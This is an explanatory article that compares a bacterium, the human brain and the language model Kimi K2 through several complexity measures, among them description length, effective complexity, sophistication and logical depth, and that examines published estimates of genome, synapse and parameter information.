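# Comparing AI systems, brains and cells by complexity: the measures, the forecasts and the moral arguments

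## The three systems and what "more complex" can mean

In everyday use, "complexity" loosely means how much there is to a thing and how intricately its parts work together. Some people say that a brain, or even a single living cell, is more complex than any artificial intelligence (AI) system; others say that AI is about to catch up. Scientists have proposed many complexity measures, which are rules for assigning a number to a system, or to a description of it, to represent how complex it is. Different measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

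Whether a bacterium looks simpler or more complex than a word processor depends on the measure. According to the blogger Malmesbury's *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, the genome of a common bacterium (the inherited instructions in its DNA) is more than a thousand times shorter than the files of Microsoft Word, so the bacterium looks simpler if we measure the length of the instructions. It looks far more complex if we measure the difficulty of producing something that works, because software companies write word processors all the time and nobody can build a bacterium from scratch nearly as easily. Both can be true because short instructions can be very hard to come up with. Malmesbury even argues that people cannot build a butterfly because butterflies are too simple, since they get an enormous amount done with very few instructions.

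### A bacterium, a brain and a language model

Three reference systems make good test cases for such claims: the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, an adult human brain, and the language model Kimi K2.

*E. coli* is a single-celled bacterium, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, that lives in the human gut. Its DNA is a double strand built from four chemical letters, which sit opposite each other in pairs. The standard laboratory strain has about 4.6 million of these base pairs. Stretches of DNA called genes carry the instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's tasks, such as digesting sugar or turning the tails it swims with.

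The length of such a text is usually measured in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits, so the *E. coli* genome comes to about 9.2 million bits, or 1.15 megabytes at eight bits to the byte. (Malmesbury rounds the genome up to 5 million letters and gets 1.25 megabytes.) It is easy to get such figures wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. In the unrevised transcript of The Jim Rutt Show's *Seth Lloyd on Measuring Complexity*, Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, puts the DNA of a bacterium at a few billion bits, which is hundreds of times too many and closer to the figure for a human being.

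The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses and chemicals. One neuron acts on another at a junction called a synapse. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* reports about 7,000 synapses per neuron, which makes roughly 6×10<sup>14</sup> in all. Synapses are tiny, and anatomists have to extrapolate from small tissue samples, so a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> is safer than a single number. Synapses also differ in strength, and experience changes their strength, which is a large part of how brains learn.

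Artificial neural networks borrow from this picture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results (Quanta Magazine, 2021). In modern networks, it then applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training adjusts these parameters a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on a large set of examples. People often compare parameters to synapses because both set how strongly one unit affects another, but a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry rather than a single number.

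Kimi K2 is a large language model, a very big network that produces text by predicting what comes next. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly every one of its 61 layers contains 384 sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the layer uses eight of these, which may differ from one token to the next, plus one expert that always runs. As a result, only about 32.6 billion parameters, 3 per cent of the total, are active for a given token.

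For the amount of computing that went into training, the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal-point numbers. FLOP/s, which looks confusingly similar, is the number of such operations per second, so it describes the speed of a machine and not the size of a job. To process a token, a network needs about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a common rule of thumb:

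training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Kimi K2 that is 6 × (32.6×10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.5×10<sup>12</sup>), or about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The true total is somewhat higher, because the rule ignores some of the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, and the token count leaves out the later stage of training on using software tools.

| Reference system | Basic figures |
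|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4.6 million base pairs, or 9.2 million bits |
| Adult human brain | about 86 billion neurons; 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses |
| Kimi K2 | about 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active per token; 15.5 trillion training tokens; roughly 3×10<sup>24</sup> training FLOP |

Stronger models than Kimi K2 exist. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places very near the best models of any company at its release. K2's advantage is that its size and the amount of its training are on record, while outsiders have to guess these figures for many leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the number of facts it can recall, and the method can be checked against the Kimi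 models because their real size is public. For four models of about one trillion parameters each, the estimates run from 682 billion, for K2 itself, to 1.4 trillion. An error of that size hardly matters when two systems differ a thousandfold, but using a published count avoids it. K2's technical report names four kinds of training text (web pages, code, mathematics and general knowledge), but Moonshot has not disclosed where the text came from, according to the article *Born To Be Agentic*.

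### Hard to describe, hard to create, or highly organised

Lloyd told The Jim Rutt Show that in the 1980s he spent a month in the basement of the MIT library looking up measures of complexity. He found that nearly every field had its own, and he later gave a talk on 31 of them. *Complex systems* (Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner, 2016) sets out his way of sorting them as three questions about a thing: how hard it is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is.

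Complexity of description is measured in bits. The best-known measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Malmesbury's comparison of a genome with a word processor uses file size in place of that length.

Difficulty of creation can be measured in hours, energy, money or steps of computation, such as the 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train Kimi K2. Lloyd and the physicist Heinz Pagels also devised thermodynamic depth, which measures the physical resources that went into making a system. In Lloyd's view, a bacterium scores very high on it because evolution took billions of years and countless dead bacteria to arrive at the present design. The puzzle about bacteria and software comes from confusing two of Lloyd's questions, since the bacterium's genome is short but the process that produced it was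 very long.

Organisation is the hardest of the three to define. Some measures gauge how much description a system's regular structure needs, leaving out random details. Others gauge the relationships among the parts. Mutual information, for example, is how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the state of another.

A few measures fit under more than one question. Logical depth, for example, is the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, so it is a measure of creation that depends on a measure of description.

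Ladyman and Wiesner (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, think that complexity has many facets, which would explain why the list of measures keeps growing. Gell-Mann and Lloyd agree that no single quantity could capture everything people mean by the word, although they favour one they call effective complexity, which they consider closest to ordinary usage. Lloyd advises using whichever measure works for the purpose. That is sensible for an engineer who wants to compress a file, but riskier in a dispute over whether brains outrank machines, because each side can choose a measure that favours its own view.

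There is also a tradition in physics that treats "complex" as a kind of system and not as a matter of degree. Holovatch and colleagues separate complex systems from merely complicated ones. Write σ<sub>i</sub> for the state of part i and M for the strengths of the interactions among the parts. In a complicated system the states change under fixed interactions:

dσ<sub>i</sub>/dt = F(σ, M)

In a complex system the interactions change as well, and the states help to change them:

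dM/dt = G(σ, M)

Genes are one of their examples, since the products of active genes alter how other genes affect one another. *E. coli* therefore qualifies as complex, and so, presumably, does a brain, whose synapses change as it works. Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers a question, which would make it merely complicated. But for every text, the model also computes how much each token should influence the others. If M stands for those momentary influences, they do depend on the state of the network, and the model looks complex. Which classification is right depends on how one chooses to describe the model, and the equations don't determine that choice.

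### Boundary, grain, and the choice between specification and finished system

Before measuring a system's complexity, we have to choose, among other things, what counts as part of it. A genome, for example, does nothing without a cell to read it. Prospect magazine describes how researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, the smallest genome anyone had found that could support a living cell. Many viruses have much smaller genomes, but they can multiply only by using the machinery of the cells they infect. A virus alone is simpler than any bacterium, but a system that includes everything the virus needs to multiply contains an entire living cell.

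Kimi K2's parameters are similarly a file that does nothing until a program runs it on a set of chips. A comparison that counts the cell along with the genome should therefore count the computer along with the file. Malmesbury guesses that the parts of a cell outside its DNA contribute little information, because natural selection does not work on them in the way it works on DNA. Several commenters on the essay think leaving them out spoils the comparison.

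Grain is the level of detail at which one describes a system. One could describe *E. coli* by listing its few thousand kinds of chemical reaction, by locating each of its several million protein molecules, or by locating each of its roughly hundred billion atoms. Each finer level makes the description much longer. Lloyd's remedy is to say first where the bacterium lives and what it has to do there, which is to feed and reproduce, and then leave out whatever doesn't affect that. An ecologist studying which microbes eat which would leave out more than a biochemist would.

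We don't know how much detail a description of the brain needs. A commenter on Malmesbury's essay cites a workshop report on running a brain as software, in which the storage needed ranges from 8,000 to 1 million terabytes. That range covers only the levels of detail that the participants thought most likely to be sufficient. Kimi K2 is easier to describe because its parameters and the program that runs them determine what it computes, so the description can leave out the electrons in the chips.

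The remaining choice is between a specification and a finished system. A specification is the set of instructions that produces a system, such as a genome or the code that runs a training process. The finished system is what exists after growth, learning or training, such as a living cell, an adult brain or a trained set of parameters. For the brain, the two differ greatly in size. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or some 6 billion bits, and the brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. That is less than one bit of genome for every ten thousand synapses, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. It must instead supply rules for growth and learning, with experience and chance determining the rest.

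Malmesbury argues from the size of the genome that a person's brain is probably not among the five most complex objects in the room they are sitting in. The argument holds at most for the brain's specification. Commenters pointed out that a brain can hold far more information than the genome that built it, just as a trained network usually holds far more than its training code. The size of the genome does still limit how many of the finished brain's connections can be inborn, because each inborn connection, such as one that makes a malnourished animal burn less energy on keeping warm, has to come from somewhere in the DNA.

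Comparing one system's instructions with another's end product can make either system look more complex. At eight bits per parameter, the finished Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, more than a thousand times the size of one copy of the human genome. But the code that trained it would look just as small beside the synapses of an adult brain. Even comparing two specifications requires deciding where each system's boundary lies, because Kimi K2 came from both its code and 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Anyone who counts that text as part of the model's specification should also add the sights and sounds of childhood to the genome.

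## Length of the shortest description

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed the idea of description length in the 1960s. The measure applies to strings of symbols, so we must write a bacterium or a brain down as a string before we can find its description length. The string depends on where we draw the system's boundary and how finely we describe it.

### Definition, invariance and limits

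Take a string x and a reference machine U, meaning the computer or programming language that runs the programs. The description length of x is then

K<sub>U</sub>(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U(p) is what the machine prints when it runs p. A stretch of DNA that repeats the letters AT half a million times has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. A million letters picked at random need about two million bits, because a program can do little except list them.

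Most strings, like the random one, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs more than ten bits shorter than that, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Random strings therefore score highest for their length, which is not what people usually mean by "complex". A page of random letters scores higher than a page of Shakespeare. If someone reset every synapse in a brain at random, the brain would stop working, but its description length would probably go up.

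K depends on the choice of U, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, written in the language of U, that runs programs for V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The added length is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. An interpreter for U programs written in the language of V gives the same result in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

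No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a billion bits. But that string would have been printed by a program of little more than a million bits, so its K could not be as high as a billion. Chaitin proved the stronger result that for any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its K exceeds L.

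Compressing something gives an upper bound on its K, because the compressed file, together with the program that unpacks it, is one description of the original. A better compressor may later lower that bound. Comparing the sizes of two compressed files therefore compares only upper bounds, and the shortest descriptions may come in the opposite order.

Mathematicians can usually ignore the constant c because they study strings that grow without limit, and any fixed number becomes negligible next to them. But c matters a great deal when we compare two particular objects. Machines U and V are certain to rank two objects the same way only if the objects' description lengths differ by more than 2c. If the difference is smaller, the order can flip, and someone can easily choose a machine that gives the order they want. A commenter on Malmesbury's essay imagined an operating system that starts the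 game Tetris whenever someone opens an empty file, which gives Tetris a description of zero bits on that machine.

### Is a person simpler than Microsoft Word?

Malmesbury compares Microsoft Word, which takes up 2.1 gigabytes, with people as well as bacteria. A person's two copies of the genome, one from each parent, total 6.2 billion letters, or 1.55 gigabytes at two bits a letter. Malmesbury adds that natural selection maintains only about 10 per cent of this, and the rest drifts at random without noticeable consequences. The maintained part comes to 155 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of Word.

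A good explanation for why genomes stay so short is that copying introduces errors, which natural selection has to remove as fast as they appear. Suppose a text of L letters gets T copies, and each letter has a chance μ of changing in each copy. The expected number of perfect copies is T(1 − μ)<sup>L</sup>. The text survives only if this is at least one, so L can be at most about ln(T)/μ. With ten copies and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 230 letters. Better copying machinery would raise the limit, but once errors are rare, a further improvement saves so few offspring that chance outweighs the benefit, especially in small populations. Malmesbury offers the mathematics as a metaphor, not a model of real DNA, but the general point is sound, and programmers face no such limit. However, the limit applies to the specification, so we can infer little from it about how much a grown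 brain can hold.

The weakest part of the comparison is the figure for Word. Software companies care about development time and reliability, and hardly at all about size, so the installed files are probably far longer than the shortest program that behaves the same way. One commenter remembers Word coming on about ten floppy disks, or some 14 megabytes, less than a tenth of Malmesbury's figure for a person. Another points to .kkrieger, a shooting game of less than 100 kilobytes with detailed textures, several weapons and a full soundtrack, and thinks an ordinary version would take at least a gigabyte. If bloat can make a program ten thousand times longer, we can't tell from a tenfold difference in file size which description is shorter.

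Genomes also compress, but much less. Dynomight reports in *How Much Information is in DNA?* that the best methods shrink a single copy by only about 25 per cent. The second copy is so similar to the first that it should add almost nothing, so both together need about 4.6 billion bits, or 570 megabytes. Some programs shrink a genome by more than 99 per cent by storing only its differences from a reference genome that the user already has. The result measures how one person differs from other people and leaves out nearly all the information needed to make a person.

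Dynomight prefers to measure the information in a genome by its phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity. For a human embryo, this is the length of the shortest compressed version of any DNA that would still produce a person with the same looks and abilities. Dynomight guesses that it would be 2 to 25 per cent of the 12 billion bits in the genome's two copies, or 30 to 375 megabytes. (The essay's own total is twice as large because Dynomight counts the two bits per letter twice.) Nobody knows how to find the real number, since biologists can't yet say what much of the DNA does. Malmesbury's figure of 155 megabytes falls within the range, so the human side of the comparison is at least reasonable, but no comparable estimate exists for Word.

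Malmesbury also measures the genome without the cell that reads it. In the terms of the invariance theorem, the genome and Word are programs for different reference machines, since the genome runs on a living cell and Word runs on a particular kind of processor. To compare them, we need the length of an interpreter, and we have only rough guesses. One commenter would be surprised if simulating the machinery that reads DNA took more than 1 to 10 megabytes of code.

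A much larger figure comes from research on the origin of life. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) puts the genome of a minimal bacterium at about a million bits. To estimate the information in the cell's workings, Endres uses a computer simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 500 genes. The simulation's compressed code is about 140 megabytes, or roughly a billion bits, which Endres calls "almost certainly an overestimate". The code also contains measurements specific to that species, so it isn't quite an interpreter. But an interpreter anywhere near that size would be a thousand times as long as the genome. Adding the same 140 megabytes to the *E. coli* genome would make the bacterium's description ten times as long as the version of Word that came on floppy disks, though still much shorter than the modern version.

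Human cells probably need a longer interpreter than bacteria do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes how proteins switch human genes on and off in shifting combinations, sometimes from millions of letters away. Gene activity also depends heavily on how the DNA is folded and on chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging. Cells copy these marks when they divide, so a new cell inherits some information that is not in the DNA sequence. A reader of Dynomight's essay at Asimov Press asked how many bits it would take to describe a machine that could build a human cell from DNA, and no one had a number. Other readers mentioned the physical structure of egg and sperm, the mother's influence on the embryo, and the microbes she passes to her child.

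Malmesbury's claim can be defended in two ways. First, a genome contains instructions for building the machinery that reads it, whereas Word's files contain no instructions for building a processor. Adding the cell's description to the genome's therefore partly counts the same information twice, although the process still needs a working cell to start it. Second, the laws of physics are compact, so a short program could simulate them, including the chemistry that reads the genome. Description length doesn't depend on running time, so the program would qualify even if it took longer than the age of the universe to run, but it would still have to include a description of the first cell.

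### Counting a bacterium's molecules

Soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, scientists began to ask how many bits it takes to describe a whole cell. The introduction to a 1953 volume of essays, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*, already makes a version of today's claim about cells and AI. According to that introduction, the gap between a bacterium and "a giant electronic brain" is larger than the gap between a bacterium and a human being. Measured by description length, the gap between bacteria and computers was indeed large at the time. ILLIAC, the University of Illinois's computer, had a main memory of about 41,000 bits, compared with 9.2 million bits in the *E. coli* genome.

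The chemist Henry Linschitz worked out how to convert entropy, a physical measure of disorder, into bits, in a note that The Information Philosopher reproduces. If each molecule in a crystal can point in one of two directions, it takes one bit per molecule to say which way each one points. If they point at random, the crystal has an extra entropy of R ln 2 per mole, where R is the gas constant, or 1.377 calories per degree. Chemists find a discrepancy of about this size when they measure the heat capacity of solid carbon monoxide, whose molecules freeze facing either way. Dividing a substance's entropy per mole, in calories per degree, by 1.377 therefore gives the number of bits needed to specify the exact state of each molecule. Estimates for whole bacteria based on heat measurements range from about 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> bits.

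*Some order-disorder considerations in living systems* (Morowitz, 1955) calculates 4.6×10<sup>10</sup> bits for a typical bacterial cell, which is 5,000 times the length of the *E. coli* genome. *The Role of Cell Membrane Information Reception, Processing, and Communication* (Gatenby, 2019) credits Morowitz with a higher figure, 2×10<sup>11</sup> bits for *E. coli*. Listing the cell's atoms gives a still higher figure. Without its water, the cell has about 3×10<sup>10</sup> atoms. Naming each atom's element from a list of ten takes 3.3 bits, and giving its position with three 32-bit coordinates takes 96 more. That makes about 3×10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 375 gigabytes. A description of the same bacterium can therefore take anything from one megabyte, for the genome alone, to several hundred gigabytes, for a list of atoms.

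Gatenby concludes from such numbers that most of a cell's information comes from neither its genes nor their products. The proteins in an *E. coli* cell together contain some 8.4×10<sup>8</sup> amino acids. At 4.2 bits each, these account for about 3.4×10<sup>9</sup> bits, a small part of the cell's total. Gatenby suggests that membranes, and the differences in electrical charge across them, hold much of the rest.

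Membranes may well carry information that the genome lacks, but these counts are poor evidence for it. The protein figure counts every copy of every protein separately, although a program can describe a thousand copies almost as briefly as one. The atom counts have a more serious problem, because the exact positions of molecules in a cell are largely accidental. Most molecules move from one moment to the next, while the bacterium goes on living as before. A list of their positions therefore scores high for the same reason that a random string does.

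Morowitz later described organisms in less detail. In *The Completeness of Molecular Biology*, Morowitz (1984) looks for the smallest living thing that can reproduce on its own, and excludes viruses because he would have to count their host cells too. His candidate is a mycoplasma, one of the smallest bacteria, and he counts only the information in its DNA, about 1.6 million bits. His 1955 figure was nearly 30,000 times higher, and the mycoplasma's smaller size explains only a little of the difference.

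### Whether growth adds information

Several commenters on Malmesbury's essay objected that a genome is more like a seed than a blueprint. The video game Minecraft builds an enormous landscape from a short number called the seed. Perhaps an embryo does something similar, so that the finished animal is far more complex than its DNA.

A theorem about description length says otherwise, so long as nothing else gets in. If f is any rule that a computer can carry out, then

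K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

because we can always describe the output by giving the input and the rule. One commenter made the same point through Minecraft. Suppose we want a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular place, and it takes 100 bits to specify. We would have to search through about 2<sup>100</sup> seeds, or 10<sup>30</sup>, to find one that happens to produce it. The game can turn a seed into an intricate landscape, but it won't turn it into the landscape we wanted. Protein folding works the same way. The way a protein folds is very hard to calculate, but a random gene still gives a useless protein, so whatever makes the protein useful has to be in the DNA.

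Chance and surroundings also affect how an embryo develops, so one genome could lead to many slightly different adults. These effects add to the description length of each adult, and much of what they add is accidental. The amount they add varies by organ. Identical twins have very similar faces even when they grow up apart, so the genome must determine most of a face's shape, but it determines much less of an adult brain.

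Learning, unlike growth, takes in large amounts of outside information and keeps what is useful. A trained language model needs a longer description than its training code because it has learned from text, and a brain can likewise need a longer description than its genome because it learns. This is the best reply to the claim that a brain must be simpler than Microsoft Word because its genome is.

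A chess program that learns by playing only against itself is an exception to this reply. It can become very good starting from only the rules. It takes in no outside data, so by the theorem its final weights have a description hardly longer than its training code plus any random numbers it used. Yet the weights contain much useful knowledge about chess that was not available before. A commenter noticed the general problem that if a goal is simple, "try everything and keep what works best" is a short program, so the best solution has a short description however elaborate it looks. Description length can show that bits must have come from somewhere, but it doesn't measure how useful they are or how much work it took to get them.

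### The brain–DNA paradox

Grandpierre (2012), in *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life*, presents the difference in size between the genome and the brain as a paradox. Human DNA holds about 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The brain has 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> neurons with about 10,000 connections each, and at one bit per connection that makes 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> bits. But the brain is only a part of the body, and a whole organism ought to be at least as complex as one of its parts. (The upper figure is too high, since it assumes a hundred times more neurons than the brain has. The gap remains enormous without it.)

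Grandpierre, an astronomer, tries to resolve the paradox by placing the two numbers on different levels. He argues that the genome governs every chemical reaction in every cell, which is a deeper level of complexity than the connections among neurons. Counting one bit per reaction, he calculates that the brain's chemistry produces more than 4×10<sup>18</sup> bits every second. This makes the difficulty worse, since the DNA then has to account for even more information.

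A simpler solution is that experience and chance can supply the difference between the 10<sup>9</sup> bits of a specification and the 10<sup>15</sup> bits of part of a finished system. Grandpierre dismisses experience because, he says, we consciously take in fewer than 100 bits a second, for instance when reading, which comes to no more than about 10<sup>11</sup> bits over a lifetime. But conscious attention is the wrong thing to measure, since the optic nerves alone carry about ten million bits a second, or 10<sup>16</sup> bits in about thirty years. Most of that is repetitive and the brain keeps only a fraction, but the input is plentiful. Random variation in how neurons grow supplies more bits, whether or not they are useful.

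### Genomes, synapses and weights in bytes

For the finished brain, we need to know how many bits a synapse holds. Grandpierre's single bit is a convention. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the number from a tiny block of rat brain tissue. They compared pairs of synapses where one neuron connects twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses in a pair have been through the same history of signals, so they should have the same strength, and any difference in their size shows how imprecise the mechanism is. The pairs were very closely matched. Given the full range of sizes in the tissue, that precision allows about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 26). Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, used a different statistical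 method and got 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

At 4.7 bits each, the 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in a human brain hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. The later estimate lowers this by at most an eighth, far less than the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses. A more doubtful assumption is that synapses throughout the human brain are like those in one region of a rat's.

The size of Kimi K2's file depends on how precisely it records each parameter. The 1.04 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each, and half that at 8 bits. Both figures are upper bounds on the length of the shortest description, since a network may not use all the precision it has. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be reproduced only by memorising them. The models could hold about 3.6 bits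 per parameter, and doubling the precision of the parameters barely increased this. At that rate Kimi K2 could hold about 0.47 terabytes, but the models in the experiment were far smaller, so the rate may not apply to it.

| Reference system | Specification | Finished system |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | genome, about 1.2 megabytes | molecules of one cell, about 6 gigabytes by Morowitz's count of 1955 |
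| Adult human brain | genome, about 775 megabytes for one copy | strengths of the synapses, about 60 to 600 terabytes |
| Kimi K2 | training code, perhaps 10 megabytes; training text, roughly 60 terabytes | weights, 1 to 2 terabytes as stored, or about 0.5 terabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter |

The figures for Kimi K2's specification are rough guesses. Moonshot has not published the full training code, and the size of the text is an estimate based on about four characters per token.

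On these numbers, the brain exceeds the genome by roughly the same ratio as a model's weights exceed its training code. The synapses hold some 80,000 to 800,000 times as much information as one copy of the genome, and a terabyte of weights is about 100,000 times the size of ten megabytes of code. Kimi K2's weights are far larger than the human genome, but the finished brain holds about 125 to 1,250 times as much as the finished model, assuming 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter. The mistake of comparing a genome with finished weights matters outside philosophy, because Ray Kurzweil's forecast of when AI will match people and the "genome anchor" forecast are both based on the size of the genome.

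Even the comparison between finished systems omits part of the brain's description, because the 60 to 600 terabytes cover only how strong each synapse is, not which neurons it joins. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording the strength. The actual number per synapse must be lower, because most connections are local and follow patterns that a good description could use, but nobody knows how much lower. A language model needs hardly any bits for this, since a few pages of code specify which artificial neurons connect to which.

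## Structure as opposed to randomness, and the work of producing it

Random strings have the greatest description length, so by this measure a gas of drifting atoms is more complex than an *E. coli* cell made of the same atoms.

In the lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) lists what we would want from a better measure. It should give low values to anything that follows an easily described rule or is random in an easily described way. It should give high values to systems with many strong and varied interactions, and its values should have implications for something else we care about. Several measures meet the first two demands, but the last has proved much harder to meet.

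### Describing only the regularities

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turn this into a formula. They imagine a scientist who has one string x and wants a theory of where it came from. A theory E assigns a probability to every possible string. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities, and H(E) is the theory's entropy, which is roughly how many more bits we need to pick out one particular string once we know the theory. Then

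effective complexity of x = min { K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

x is "typical" if the theory does not make it much less likely than the theory's usual outcomes. Δ is a small allowance. The second condition requires the theory and the leftover details together to describe x almost as briefly as possible.

A million coin tosses have a description length of about a million bits but a very low effective complexity, because the best theory of them is "a string of a million bits, all equally likely". Specifying that theory requires only the length, which takes about 20 bits plus a small overhead. A million zeros also score very low. Ay and colleagues prove that random strings always score low and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

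Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is a close relative. It splits a near-shortest description of x into a program p, which holds the regularities, and data d, which holds the accidents:

sophistication of x = min { |p| : U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here c is again a small allowance. The program p must also halt on any data. Otherwise p could be a tiny general-purpose interpreter, and everything interesting about x would end up in d. *Meaningful Information* describes what happens as we raise the limit on p's length. When the limit is near zero, p and d together are about as long as x. As the limit rises, the total shrinks until it reaches K(x), after which a longer p doesn't shorten it further. The sophistication is the length of p when the total first reaches K(x).

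Effective complexity also depends on which features someone considers important. In an example from Ay and colleagues, one physicist wants a theory to explain the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, while another treats the value as chance. The first will tend to find a higher effective complexity for the same universe. The same problem arises with brains. An anatomist might treat the exact strength of each synapse as an accident of growth, while someone studying memory would treat it as a record of what the person has learned. The two could get very different numbers for the same brain.

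Nobody has calculated either measure for a real cell, brain or trained network. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Chaitin's limit on proofs of description length applies here too. We cannot prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, which is often only a few thousand bits, far less than the terabytes that leading AI models store. We can set upper limits on sophistication, because a description of the regularities cannot be much longer than a description of the whole. These limits are 9.2 million bits for the *E. coli* genome and one or two terabytes for Kimi K2's weights, but the true values could be far lower.

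### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett objects to measuring organisation in bits at all. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, argues that complex things contain evidence of a long history, so we should measure the computing time needed to produce them. His logical depth is the shortest running time among programs with little padding:

logical depth of x = min { running time of p : U(p) = x, and |p| − K(p) < s }

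A program that we could shorten by s bits contains, in Bennett's phrase, s bits of "ad-hoc assumptions", and the formula ignores such programs.

The million digits of π that start at the trillionth place appear to be deep, because the short programs known for producing them need a trillion steps or more. A program that simply lists the digits is fast, but it does not count because it is over three million bits long and we could compress it to almost nothing. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million random digits, since no program for the random digits is much shorter than the list and the list prints quickly.

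Bennett treats the shortest program that produces an object as the object's most plausible explanation, and the program's running time as the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. On this view, even a single DNA molecule has great depth because it contains evidence of a long evolution, as a small fossil does. Copying an object or padding it with random digits hardly changes its depth.

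Under what Bennett calls the slow-growth law, a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability if the process involves chance. Adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrients barely changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its depth. As the bacterium multiplies and fills the flask, it uses up a lot of energy, but the depth hardly changes because the new cells are copies. The original bacterium's depth developed over billions of years of evolution.

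This suggests that people and bacteria may not differ much in depth, because both lineages are equally old and the ancestors of *E. coli* went through far more generations than ours.

Evolution involved far more computation than training a language model. A common estimate for evolution is about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, compared with 3×10<sup>24</sup> for training Kimi K2. The evolution estimate is only a loose guide to a brain's depth, since evolution may have been wasteful and depth counts only the steps in the fastest program with little padding. Still, if we counted only the work done during the model's training, the brain would seem far deeper than the model.

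However, Kimi K2 learned from text written by people with evolved brains. That text includes discoveries that took centuries to make, and probably some published DNA sequences. By the slow-growth law, a model trained on random letters could not become much deeper than the number of steps in its training, but a model trained on deep text can, because training only has to preserve some of the depth already there. Similarly, the bacterium in the flask can make another bacterium without repeating evolution.

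The law allows this inheritance but does not guarantee it, since a fast process can easily destroy depth, for example by erasing a file. The inheritance depends on whether the weights still contain evidence of the long history behind the text. A model that can reproduce part of a real gene probably retains some of that evidence. The self-taught chess program, by contrast, starts from a short set of rules, so its depth cannot be much greater than the computation spent on training it.

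Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another as the time needed to compute the first given the second. Relative to its training text and code, Kimi K2 has a depth of at most roughly 3×10<sup>24</sup> steps. It is fair to compare this figure with what growth and learning add to a human genome, but not with the whole of evolution. If we count the evolutionary history behind the brain, we should also count the history behind the model's training text.

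These arguments give limits but no measurements. Bennett notes that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that we can never prove one shallow. *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth* estimates depth for Daisyworld, a simulated planet whose daisies affect its temperature. The method is to find the shortest program that models the system and time how long it runs. More realistic versions came out deeper, which fits intuition. But there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest, so the result may partly reflect programming choices. The article leaves real organisms to future studies.

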